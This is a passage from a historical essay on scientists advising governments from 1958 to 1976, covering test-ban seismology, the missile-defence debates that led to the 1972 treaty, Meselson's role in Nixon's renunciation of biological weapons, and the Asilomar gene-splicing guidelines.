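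The experts of 1958 had relied on the direction of the first ground movement to tell explosions from earthquakes, but this proved very unreliable because P-waves often emerge gradually from the noise. A better method compares P-waves with surface waves, which spread along the ground. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong P-waves, the earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves. Seismologists were working this out in the early 1960s, too late to help the negotiators.

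Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number had turned out to be about zero. He had also estimated 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more, but the later figure was about 7,500.

For explosions in Nevada's wet volcanic rock, the two delegations' 1959 estimates of signal strength were wrong by about the same amount. A formula published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the American estimate of 3.65 and the Soviet estimate of 4.20. But rock at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits signals much better. One kiloton there produces a magnitude of about 4.45, so even the Soviet estimate was too low for the site that mattered most to the Americans. The threshold of 4.75 would have stopped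 Soviet tests there above about 2.5 kilotons, while allowing American tests in Nevada up to about 10 kilotons.

Decoupling is still a possible way to cheat, but it has proved much harder than Latter's calculation suggested. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had cost more than that, and work on the cavity had not started. A country that wanted to cheat would also have to hide the digging.

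In 1986 scientists put American seismic instruments near the Soviet test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May, and by July American and Soviet seismologists were recording together at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, and the Reagan administration had declined to do the same. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions, so the stations never monitored a Soviet test. The project still showed that the Soviet government would let foreign seismologists work near a secret site, something it had resisted for decades. Governments agreed on the text of a comprehensive test ban in 1996.

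### Did the experts help or hinder?

The scientists arguably made the 1963 treaty possible. The 1958 conference separated a test ban from general disarmament, where it had been stuck for years, and led to formal negotiations within weeks. The conference also established that both sides could detect explosions in the air and the oceans, and the treaty bans tests in both.

But the treaty used none of the control system the experts had designed, and it did not follow their technical judgments closely. An American panel warned in 1962 that tests in space would be hard to detect, yet the treaty banned them without any means of verification. Kennedy's government accepted that risk because it judged a secret programme in space unlikely or unimportant. It could have made a similar judgment about small underground tests.

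The opposite view is that the demand for technical certainty helped to block a full ban, and the events of 1959 support it. Each new experiment or theory reopened a question that diplomats had thought settled, and opponents of a ban could always ask for another study. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Washington welcomed Technical Working Group 2 partly as an excuse to put off deciding how much risk to accept. They also blame the scientists who favoured a ban, whose hopes may have made the 1958 advice too confident. If the Geneva report had made clear how little could be concluded from one explosion, the later revisions would have done less damage.

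But technical doubt cannot have been the main obstacle for long. By the late 1960s monitoring met the Americans' own earlier standard, yet governments took almost thirty more years to agree on a full ban. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing, the Senate would probably have rejected a comprehensive treaty, and Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections. The demand for certainty probably did the most harm in 1959 and early 1960, when Eisenhower and Khrushchev both seemed to want a ban and their scientists were arguing about half a unit of seismic magnitude.

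## Missile defence, presidential science advisers and Soviet colleagues, 1957–1973

James Fisk and Robert Bacher, two of the American experts at Geneva in 1958, belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which Eisenhower had brought into the White House a few months earlier. For the next fifteen years its current and former members argued about defence against ballistic missiles, privately with presidents, publicly before senators and at suburban meetings, and unofficially with Soviet scientists. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned most of what these scientists had opposed, but politicians on both sides had their own reasons for wanting it.

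### A committee with direct access

Truman had set up a Science Advisory Committee in April 1951, inside the agency that managed production for the Korean War. According to Rigden's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007), Truman never asked it for advice, and its members nearly resigned together. The dispute over Oppenheimer's clearance weakened scientists further. A LexisNexis guide to PSAC's records describes them as fighting among themselves, scattered across many government committees and cut off from the Oval Office.

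On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed only 84 kilograms, but the rocket that lifted it could also have carried a weapon to Western Europe and perhaps further. Teller said on television that the United States had lost a battle greater than Pearl Harbor. Eisenhower knew from secret information that the danger was smaller than it looked. The armed services were also pressing him, each for its own missile programme, and the scientists seemed to have less at stake.

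Eisenhower met the committee on 15 October. Its chairman, Isidor Rabi, had been a friend since Eisenhower's time as president of Columbia University. Rabi proposed a presidential science adviser, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower agreed and gave Killian the post. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he moved the committee into the White House on 21 November.

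Presidents appointed the members, normally on the science adviser's recommendation, so the existing circle had a large part in choosing its successors. Four of the fourteen people who represented the committee at the October meeting worked at MIT, and many members knew one another from wartime projects. David Beckler, who ran the committee's staff, thought this background made the early PSAC an "unusually effective" team, though it also made the team narrow.

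The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) reported to the president, unlike the General Advisory Committee, which had reported to the Atomic Energy Commission and did not meet Truman before he decided on the hydrogen bomb. PSAC supervised panels with several hundred other scientists. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a book by two physicists, describes its main job as checking the sometimes self-serving recommendations that government agencies sent to the White House. On a nuclear test ban, for example, PSAC gave Eisenhower a second opinion after years in which he had heard mainly from opponents. Shortly before his death, Eisenhower told Killian that "this bunch of scientists" was one of the few groups in Washington that seemed to want to help the country rather than themselves.

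### Why attack looked cheaper than defence

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming warhead. The American interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads. Spartan, with a range of about 400 miles, was meant to explode in space. Sprint, a much faster, short-range missile, was meant to destroy any warheads that Spartan missed after they entered the atmosphere.

Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads at cities, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. If the defender fires one interceptor at each warhead, about 20 warheads get through. With two interceptors per warhead, about 4 get through (100 × 0.2²). Even with three, there is about a 55 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through, and a single warhead could destroy much of a city.

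Decoys make this much worse. In space there is no air to slow anything down, so a metal-coated balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. If each warhead comes with nine decoys that radar can't tell from it, the defender faces 1,000 objects. Firing two interceptors at each object takes 2,000 interceptors, compared with 200 without decoys. If the defender has only 200 and fires them at different objects at random, they will hit about 16 warheads, and about 84 will get through.

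In this example, every warhead the attacker adds, with its decoys, forces the defender to buy 20 more interceptors. The defender can keep up without outspending the attacker only if each interceptor costs at most a twentieth as much as a warhead with its missile and decoys. Even without decoys, an attacker could send more warheads than the defender had interceptors, or destroy the defender's radars first. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war.

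The example assumes perfect decoys and a defender who wants to save every city. Defending missile silos is easier because the defender can wait until the atmosphere has slowed the light decoys and needs to save only enough missiles to retaliate. Scientists who thought defending cities was hopeless could therefore support defending silos without contradicting themselves.

They also had a strategic objection that applied even if the technology worked moderately well. The other side would build more warheads to overwhelm the defence. In a crisis, each side might also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened retaliation. The first effect was already visible. The Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 interceptors around Moscow, in a system Americans called Galosh. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, this gave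 the Pentagon an excuse to develop missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads each, with thousands of warheads in all.

### The advice to McNamara and Johnson

| System | Main purpose | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nike-Zeus (after Sputnik) | Defend American cities against Soviet missiles | Never deployed |
| Nike-X (proposed 1963) | The same, with Sprint added | Never deployed |
| Galosh (Soviet, 1960s) | Defend Moscow | Fewer than 100 interceptors by the late 1960s |
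| Sentinel (1967) | Defend the whole United States lightly against China | Halted in February 1969 |
| Safeguard (1969) | Defend American Minuteman missiles against a Soviet first strike | One site finished in 1975 and closed within months |

Science advisers and other officials had helped to stop Nike-Zeus and Nike-X before the public paid much attention to either. In January 1967 Johnson consulted all four men who had served as presidential science adviser and all three who had directed research at the Pentagon. Herbert York, one of the seven, later wrote that they unanimously advised against trying to defend the population from a Soviet attack. They were less united about a light defence against China.

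Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, already agreed with them about the Soviet Union. In June he and Johnson tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. On 18 September McNamara explained in a speech in San Francisco why defending cities against Soviet missiles made no sense. He then announced Sentinel, a thin system against China, which did not yet have long-range missiles.

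Rathjens and Kaysen, who had both worked on defence policy in government, attribute the decision to the coming election. Johnson had reason to fear that Republicans would attack him for leaving the country undefended, much as Kennedy had attacked the Eisenhower administration over an alleged missile gap in 1960. The science advisers had ample access to Johnson, and he did reject the heavy system they most opposed. But their advice gave him no answer to voters who would ask why he was not defending them.

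### Garwin, Bethe and the suburbs

As a confidential adviser, Hans Bethe had long opposed missile defence. As pressure for deployment grew, he decided to prepare scientists outside government for a public debate. He gave a lecture in June 1967, then revised it after the decision to deploy Sentinel and got the Defense Department's permission to include some previously secret material. In December he and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and former PSAC member, spoke at a scientific meeting where the publisher of *Scientific American* happened to be in the audience. The magazine published their article in March 1968. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, the article probably did more than any other document to turn scientists against the system.

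The Army's choice of sites helped the opposition. Eight of the first ten areas it announced were near major cities, although Spartan's range made this unnecessary. Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, wrote to Bethe that a base with Sprints five miles from the city centre looked like the start of a heavy defence against the Soviet Union. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told a secret session in October 1968 that he considered Sentinel "the foundation stone" of such a defence.

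That same month John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read in his local paper that the Army was considering sites in the western suburbs. He and his colleagues studied the published material for two weeks and telephoned the Sentinel command with questions. They then went to newspapers and television stations, and about ten of them gave speeches, some using their holidays. When an official asked at a briefing how far from Chicago the base could be, the colonel in charge refused to answer "for security reasons". The physicists pointed out to reporters that anyone could work it out from Spartan's published range.

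They also handed out a map of the sixty square miles that one of the warheads would destroy if it exploded by accident. Most scientists in the campaign thought such an accident unlikely and worried much more about an arms race, but the public was much less interested in that. The Argonne group defended the tactic by saying that an accident might be as likely as a missile attack on Chicago, and that residents should have a say in whether to take the risk. That is a fair argument for telling people about the danger. But the campaign succeeded mainly by warning of an accident. That argument had little to do with whether the United States should have missile defences, and the government could answer it by moving the bases.

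More than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts, where local citizens led the opposition and recruited the former science adviser Jerome Wiesner to speak. Primack and von Hippel, who favoured this sort of activism, give the Argonne scientists the most credit for stopping Sentinel. A Pentagon study of newspaper editorials supports their view, finding that papers that had backed Sentinel began to oppose it once the Chicago physicists started their protest.

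Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, halted work on Sentinel at the end of February 1969. On 14 March Nixon announced that he would move the bases away from cities, rename the system Safeguard and use it mainly to protect Minuteman missiles. Laird soon told senators that Sentinel had been "potentially provocative" because it could have grown into a defence of the cities, an argument critics had been making for more than a year.

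### The Senate votes

Nixon's change also made the critics' case harder to make. Days earlier, Bethe and Jack Ruina, a former Pentagon research official, had testified to a Senate subcommittee. As *Time* reported in *The ABM*, they mainly attacked Spartan and the defence against China. Bethe expected China to design its missiles with the American defence in mind. But he called Sentinel's components "well designed" and accepted using Sprints to protect Minuteman sites, which was close to the purpose Nixon then chose.

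Opponents now argued that Safeguard was a poor way to protect missiles, partly because a few vulnerable radars controlled it. Supporters replied that engineers could solve such problems and that the Soviet build-up required some response. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to block the system. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, though the tie would have defeated it anyway, and Safeguard went ahead at two sites.

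The administration had promised to show that the technology worked before asking for more sites, but it asked for them the next year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved two further sites to defend missiles and refused four meant mainly for defence against China. The full Senate barely approved the two sites, after a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American arms negotiator called the expansion essential to his talks with the Soviet Union. In 1971 the committee also refused a site to defend Washington.

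### Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957 with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for an end to the arms race. At first they gave Soviet and American scientists almost their only chance to discuss nuclear policy together. They also led to smaller meetings, including a Soviet–American study group on disarmament.

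American scientists used these meetings to argue against missile defence. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a 2022 study on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks the evidence for their influence step by step. It relies heavily on Matthew Evangelista, the political scientist who wrote *Unarmed Forces*. The best evidence is that the head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American arguments in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who had met him before and after this change attributed it to those meetings.

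By 1967 Soviet participants disagreed openly about missile defence. At a conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits and a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the smaller study group that December. Soviet scientists could have read the American arguments in journals, but those articles discussed American interests. At Pugwash, they could ask people they had come to trust whether limits would also benefit the Soviet Union.

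The Soviet government still chose its country's participants, watched what they said and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. The participants had to sound independent enough for Western colleagues to take them seriously, but loyal enough to be allowed to attend again. Some had good connections through the Academy of Sciences and with members of the government's arms control commission. But they had no counterpart to the Senate hearings or the meeting in Reading, so if officials rejected their advice, they had nowhere else to take it.

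### Sakharov's attempts to influence Khrushchev

In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) argues that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had better access than most. In 1958 he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, to ask Khrushchev to call off a planned series of tests, but Khrushchev refused.

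In July 1961 Khrushchev told a gathering of weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would help the United States and endanger the test ban talks. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev replied in a long speech at dinner, telling him in front of everyone to leave foreign policy to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work and helped design the fifty-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, the largest ever tested. The next year he tried to prevent a test that he thought merely duplicated another and would cause needless deaths from fallout. He reached Khrushchev by telephone but could not stop the test.

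In 1967 Sakharov wrote to the party leadership to support the American proposal to limit missile defences and to ask permission to publish an article on the subject. The leadership refused. In 1968 he made the case in an essay on peace and intellectual freedom that circulated privately in the Soviet Union and then appeared in the West. The government barred him from secret work. In 1980, after years of campaigning for human rights, it exiled him to the closed city of Gorky.

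Oppenheimer also lost his access to secrets, but he could still publish, teach and travel. An American scientist who lost an argument in private could go to Congress or the press and keep his job, as Bethe did. Sakharov's first public dissent ended his career as an adviser. Yet four years later Soviet leaders adopted the limits he had recommended, which is one reason to doubt that access or eloquence alone explains which scientists succeeded.

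### The origins of the 1972 treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country 200 interceptors across two sites, one near its capital and one near a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each. A companion agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to an American community of arms control experts. Nobody had fought a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, he argued, so leaders depended on theories about deterrence and stability. American experts developed those theories, brought them into government and passed them on to Soviet colleagues. The membership of one Harvard–MIT seminar around 1960 supports his account, and also shows that the community was never limited to natural scientists.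 It included Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, Henry Kissinger, who later negotiated with Moscow for Nixon, and the economist Thomas Schelling, whose idea of arms control fitted the 1972 agreements well, according to the historian James Cameron.

Evangelista concentrates on the Soviet side. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, drafted a report on fifteen years of Pugwash. He listed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among six agreements that he said had grown out of Pugwash proposals. The report is a useful Soviet document from the time, but Millionshchikov was reporting on his own movement to his own academy, and he claimed some credit for nearly every recent arms treaty.

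Soviet officials used the Americans' strategic arguments in their own statements. Evangelista takes this as a sign that scientists had influenced them. But the officials may have heard the arguments from American diplomats, or repeated them to show they were willing to negotiate. There is very little evidence that the scientists appealed directly to Brezhnev or Kosygin, though such evidence might not have survived in such a secretive system.

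Cost and technology may also explain why Soviet leaders accepted the treaty. The Moscow system was primitive, and they may have concluded that no useful defence was possible. In that case, they gave up almost nothing for an arms control success and better relations with Washington. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the leaders were still hopeful about the technology and that scientists helped to change their minds. Evangelista himself lists the cost of the arms race and the rough equality of the two arsenals among the causes. Even if the leaders had given up on defence for technical reasons, scientists had probably told them it would not work, although not necessarily the scientists who went to Pugwash.

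On the American side, the evidence that domestic politics mattered is much better. Laird told Congress that he accepted the treaty because, after more than three years of trying, he had concluded that Congress would never fund the full Safeguard system. He had no obvious reason to advertise this failure, so his account is believable. The public campaign had helped to produce Congress's resistance, although the campaigners lost the 1969 vote. If they had won, Nixon would have had less to offer Soviet negotiators. Instead, he had a programme large enough to bargain with, even though it was too unpopular to complete.

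*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that the treaty's American supporters did not need to agree on why they wanted it. Some hoped for disarmament, others for stability, and others for an advantage over the Soviet Union. The scientists' argument about stability was only one reason to sign, but it gave officials who cared mostly about money or bargaining a respectable way to explain their support.

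The treaty held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, but it did not stop the build-up it was supposed to discourage. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing fast after 1972. The two governments had few plans for large defences that the treaty could have prevented, so its main benefit may have been to make later negotiations easier. The technical argument against missile defence also lasted. When Reagan proposed a space-based defence in the 1980s, Soviet scientists advised their government to rely on cheap countermeasures instead of building its own version, as *Physics Today* describes in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

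### The supersonic airliner and the end of PSAC

PSAC had lost influence since Eisenhower left office. Beckler thought it became less of a team after social scientists, medical researchers and people from industry joined, though a president who wanted advice on more than weapons needed such people. Under Nixon the committee doubted that missile defence would work, and some of the scientists who testified against Safeguard had advised the White House for years.

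The administration made the advisers' silence harder to justify. When a senator asked in 1969 which independent scientists had reviewed Safeguard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense named Wolfgang Panofsky, a former PSAC member. Panofsky then testified that they had only talked during a chance meeting at an airport, and that he opposed the system. If he had kept quiet, senators would have counted him as a supporter.

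The dispute over the supersonic airliner was more awkward because it involved a serving PSAC member. Garwin had rejoined the committee in 1969, a year after his article with Bethe. Also in 1969, he chaired a confidential White House panel that recommended ending government support for the aircraft. Nixon continued to support it, and in 1970 Garwin testified against it in Congress. He spoke for himself, used public information and did not reveal what the panel had written. Garwin never chaired PSAC, although Rigden attributes the public attack to its chairman. Officers of two environmental groups sued for the panel's report, and the government released it in August 1971, five months after Congress cut off funding.

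In early 1973 Nixon abolished PSAC and the science adviser's office, and gave some of their duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. Rigden regards missile defence and the airliner as the causes. They were surely important, but Nixon was also trimming the White House staff and distrusted the universities, where opposition to the Vietnam War was strong. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, but not a committee with PSAC's standing.

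Nixon's complaint was reasonable, because a president who expects his advisers to testify against him will tell them less and choose more agreeable ones. But the administration was asking Congress to vote money for the airliner while withholding its own experts' unfavourable report. Garwin's rule of keeping the president's documents secret while speaking freely from public sources protected confidential advice about as well as any rule could. It could not protect PSAC, which existed only as long as the president wanted it. The GAC, which had a legal basis in the Atomic Energy Act, had survived its disagreement with Truman over the hydrogen bomb.

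## Biologists and the control of gene splicing and germ weapons, 1969–1976

In November 1969, three months after the Senate narrowly let Safeguard go ahead, Nixon gave up biological weapons, which use living organisms to spread disease. A Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser had been arguing for this since 1963. In 1974, other biologists asked their colleagues to stop some gene-splicing experiments, and they did. Both efforts went more smoothly than most of the nuclear ones, partly because they met much weaker opposition.

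### Meselson's access to Kissinger

Matthew Meselson spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls that the agency assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, a subject he knew nothing about, and then let him switch to chemical and biological weapons. He visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland, where a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows. The colonel told him that the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

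Meselson thought the low price of germ weapons was the best reason to get rid of them. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, which suited the United States. If it developed a cheap weapon that killed on a similar scale, it would show other countries how to threaten American cities. The General Advisory Committee's majority had opposed the hydrogen bomb mainly on moral grounds, but Meselson could argue entirely from American self-interest.

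He was also friends with Henry Kissinger, whose office at Harvard was next to Meselson's laboratory. The two men got to know each other over lunch. After Nixon chose Kissinger as his adviser, they met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) also mentions the airport meeting and adds that Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare.

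Meselson's memory is not perfect. In the same interview he mistakenly says that Reagan proposed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But documents support some details of his account. He says he gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and the Meselson Archive lists a letter of 23 June 1969 in which Kissinger thanked him for it. Meselson also says Kissinger later told him that the book had made a big impression on Nixon, but this is harder to check.

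Meselson also made his case to Congress, and *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* prints part of his April 1969 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The chairman asked whether the Soviet Union could explode anthrax over American cities instead of building missiles for a first strike. Meselson answered that people would not fall ill for days and that germs do not damage missiles, so the United States could still retaliate with its full arsenal. Biological weapons were therefore useless between nuclear powers, but they offered advantages to small or poor countries without nuclear weapons.

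### The Pentagon's doubts

The government's review of these weapons began at the Pentagon. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a spring 1969 memorandum in which Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird recommended an immediate study. He later reminded an assistant that he had asked for the study and was "most interested in it".

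In October the National Security Council staff summarised the results and concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The weapons were unreliable, hard to confine to a target and too slow for a timely counterattack, and they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

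The same review led to a different outcome for chemical weapons. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and Laird's office wanted to be able to retaliate with them. Nixon promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but he kept the stockpile. Laird had also objected to lumping the chemical and biological programmes together as "CBW", and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded Nixon's decisions, began by abolishing the term. On both kinds of weapon, Nixon's decisions were close to what the Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted.

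Nixon said publicly that biological weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, but the Army's own field tests may have shown otherwise. The journalist Hoffman (2010), in *nixon decision of 1969*, an email exchange with Meselson, describes several thousand pages of reports on tests in the Pacific and Alaska. According to these reports, the Army spread live organisms over as much as 7,000 square kilometres and achieved infectious doses across wide areas. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* likewise says that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition".

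The reports may be unreliable, because their author had worked on the programme and a general who knew about the tests reportedly called them inaccurate. Hoffman also found a memo showing that 12 of the 30 tables used to predict casualties contained errors, some by a factor of ten. Richard Garwin told him that the President's Science Advisory Committee had reviewed all the results, but nobody has shown that Nixon saw them. If the weapons did work, Nixon's public explanation was weak, but Meselson's argument was stronger because other countries would have had more reason to copy them.

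### The toxin decision

The November decision left a gap. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but chemists can also make some of them in a laboratory, so officials disagreed about whether Nixon had renounced them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins. Laird and Kissinger would have kept those made by chemists. The State Department wanted to give up all of them, and so did Meselson, who wrote Kissinger a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?*

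In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins altogether. Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section of the paper had mattered to the President. That section, "The Authority and Credibility of the President", contained no science. In it Meselson had copied a line from a *Washington Post* editorial: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" He normally avoided such arguments because he saw himself as a scientific and military adviser.

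Statecraft concludes that Nixon ended toxin research because of Meselson. That may be right, since Nixon rejected the advice of Laird and Kissinger. But the State Department agreed with Meselson, and the evidence for Kissinger's remark is Meselson's own recollection. Toxins were also a minor issue, and Nixon would probably have made the same decision on biological weapons in general without Meselson.

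### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already drafted a treaty, and Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons and toxins, but provides for no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Bernard Baruch had insisted in 1946 that a treaty on atomic weapons could not work on such terms. The Americans could accept them in 1972 because they had already decided to destroy their biological weapons whatever other countries did.

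The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a much larger weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the start to about 1972, when Soviet leaders decided to use genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the Academy of Sciences. The West learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials have since denied it.

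Some Soviet biologists had encouraged the programme. Their field had fallen far behind the West's, and Zilinskas writes that they chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. The documents are still secret, and most of what historians know comes from people in the civilian part of the programme who were not told about decisions made by its leaders. Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme.

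Meselson himself was slow to recognise the violation. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had advised the CIA on the case, found this explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the team that traced the deaths to the plant.

He still thinks an unverified treaty is worth having, for a reason he learned from a former Soviet negotiator. When a government committee discusses whether to build biological weapons, the treaty lets someone from the foreign ministry argue against them by asking what will happen if other countries find out. That argument evidently did not persuade the Soviet leadership, but it may have stopped less determined governments.

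Countries later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States pulled out. Meselson blames the American pharmaceutical industry's association for opposing visits to factories. The head of Merck, a large drug company, later told him he would have welcomed the visits. In 2022 members of the convention put verification back on the agenda, ending what an Italian ambassador, quoted by CBW Events, called a "21-year-old deadlock". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports that the working group they created is due to finish its recommendations at a session on 7–11 December 2026, for a review conference in 2027.

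### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to a vector, a small piece of DNA that carries it into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene every time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, but dropped the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

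The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to form a committee. David Baltimore, a member, recalled that they sat around for a day asking "How bad does the situation look?" In July 1974 the committee published a letter in three leading journals, asking biologists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or would link bacterial DNA to tumour viruses. Researchers largely complied.

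Szilard had sought similar restraint over fission papers in 1939, but he was a refugee without a permanent post, whereas Berg's group included several of the people who had invented the technique. The group was also asking colleagues only to wait for a meeting the following February, not to give up the research for good.

### Asilomar

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls them an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists, but nearly all the participants who shaped the recommendations were biologists. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, although the Soviet programme was already trying to use gene splicing for weapons.

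The Asilomar meeting ended the pause for most experiments, although Issues in Science and Technology describes it as extending the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that participants wanted most of the work to go ahead with suitable safeguards. The basic rule was to match containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Since nobody could measure the risks yet, the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", and the rules would start strict and change as knowledge improved.

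| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened hosts and vectors | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria |
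| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors | Work that could make an organism severely dangerous to people or the environment |
| Deferred | Not to be done yet | Copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

Mammals and birds ranked above frogs and insects because their DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

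Berg and colleagues put more weight on biological barriers than on physical ones. These were bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory and vectors that could not spread to other hosts. A rough calculation shows why. A ten-litre culture can hold about 10¹³ bacteria. If one in a million escapes, ten million get out. If only one in 100 million of those can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is 0.1. Neither barrier would be enough alone, but together they make it likely that nothing survives. The expected number of survivors also rises in proportion to the size of the culture, which is why the participants wanted to defer any experiment with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

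The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently and that someone has measured both failure rates, which nobody had done by 1975. The statement acknowledged that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and that molecular biologists did not usually study the question. It asked them to work with experts on infection and ecology. That was sensible, but it also showed that the people writing the safety rules lacked some of the most relevant expertise.

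### The 1976 guidelines and why laboratories followed them

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had set up an advisory committee on gene splicing in 1974. The committee began work on detailed rules immediately after Asilomar, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines kept the four levels of physical containment, added standards for weakened bacteria and banned some experiments. Universities had to set up biosafety committees to check proposals.

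Biologists who broke the NIH guidelines could lose their laboratory grants, even though the guidelines were not law. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar power over physicists because it paid for so much of their research. Presidents and generals did not depend on research grants, so the threat of losing them could never have restrained the hydrogen bomb.

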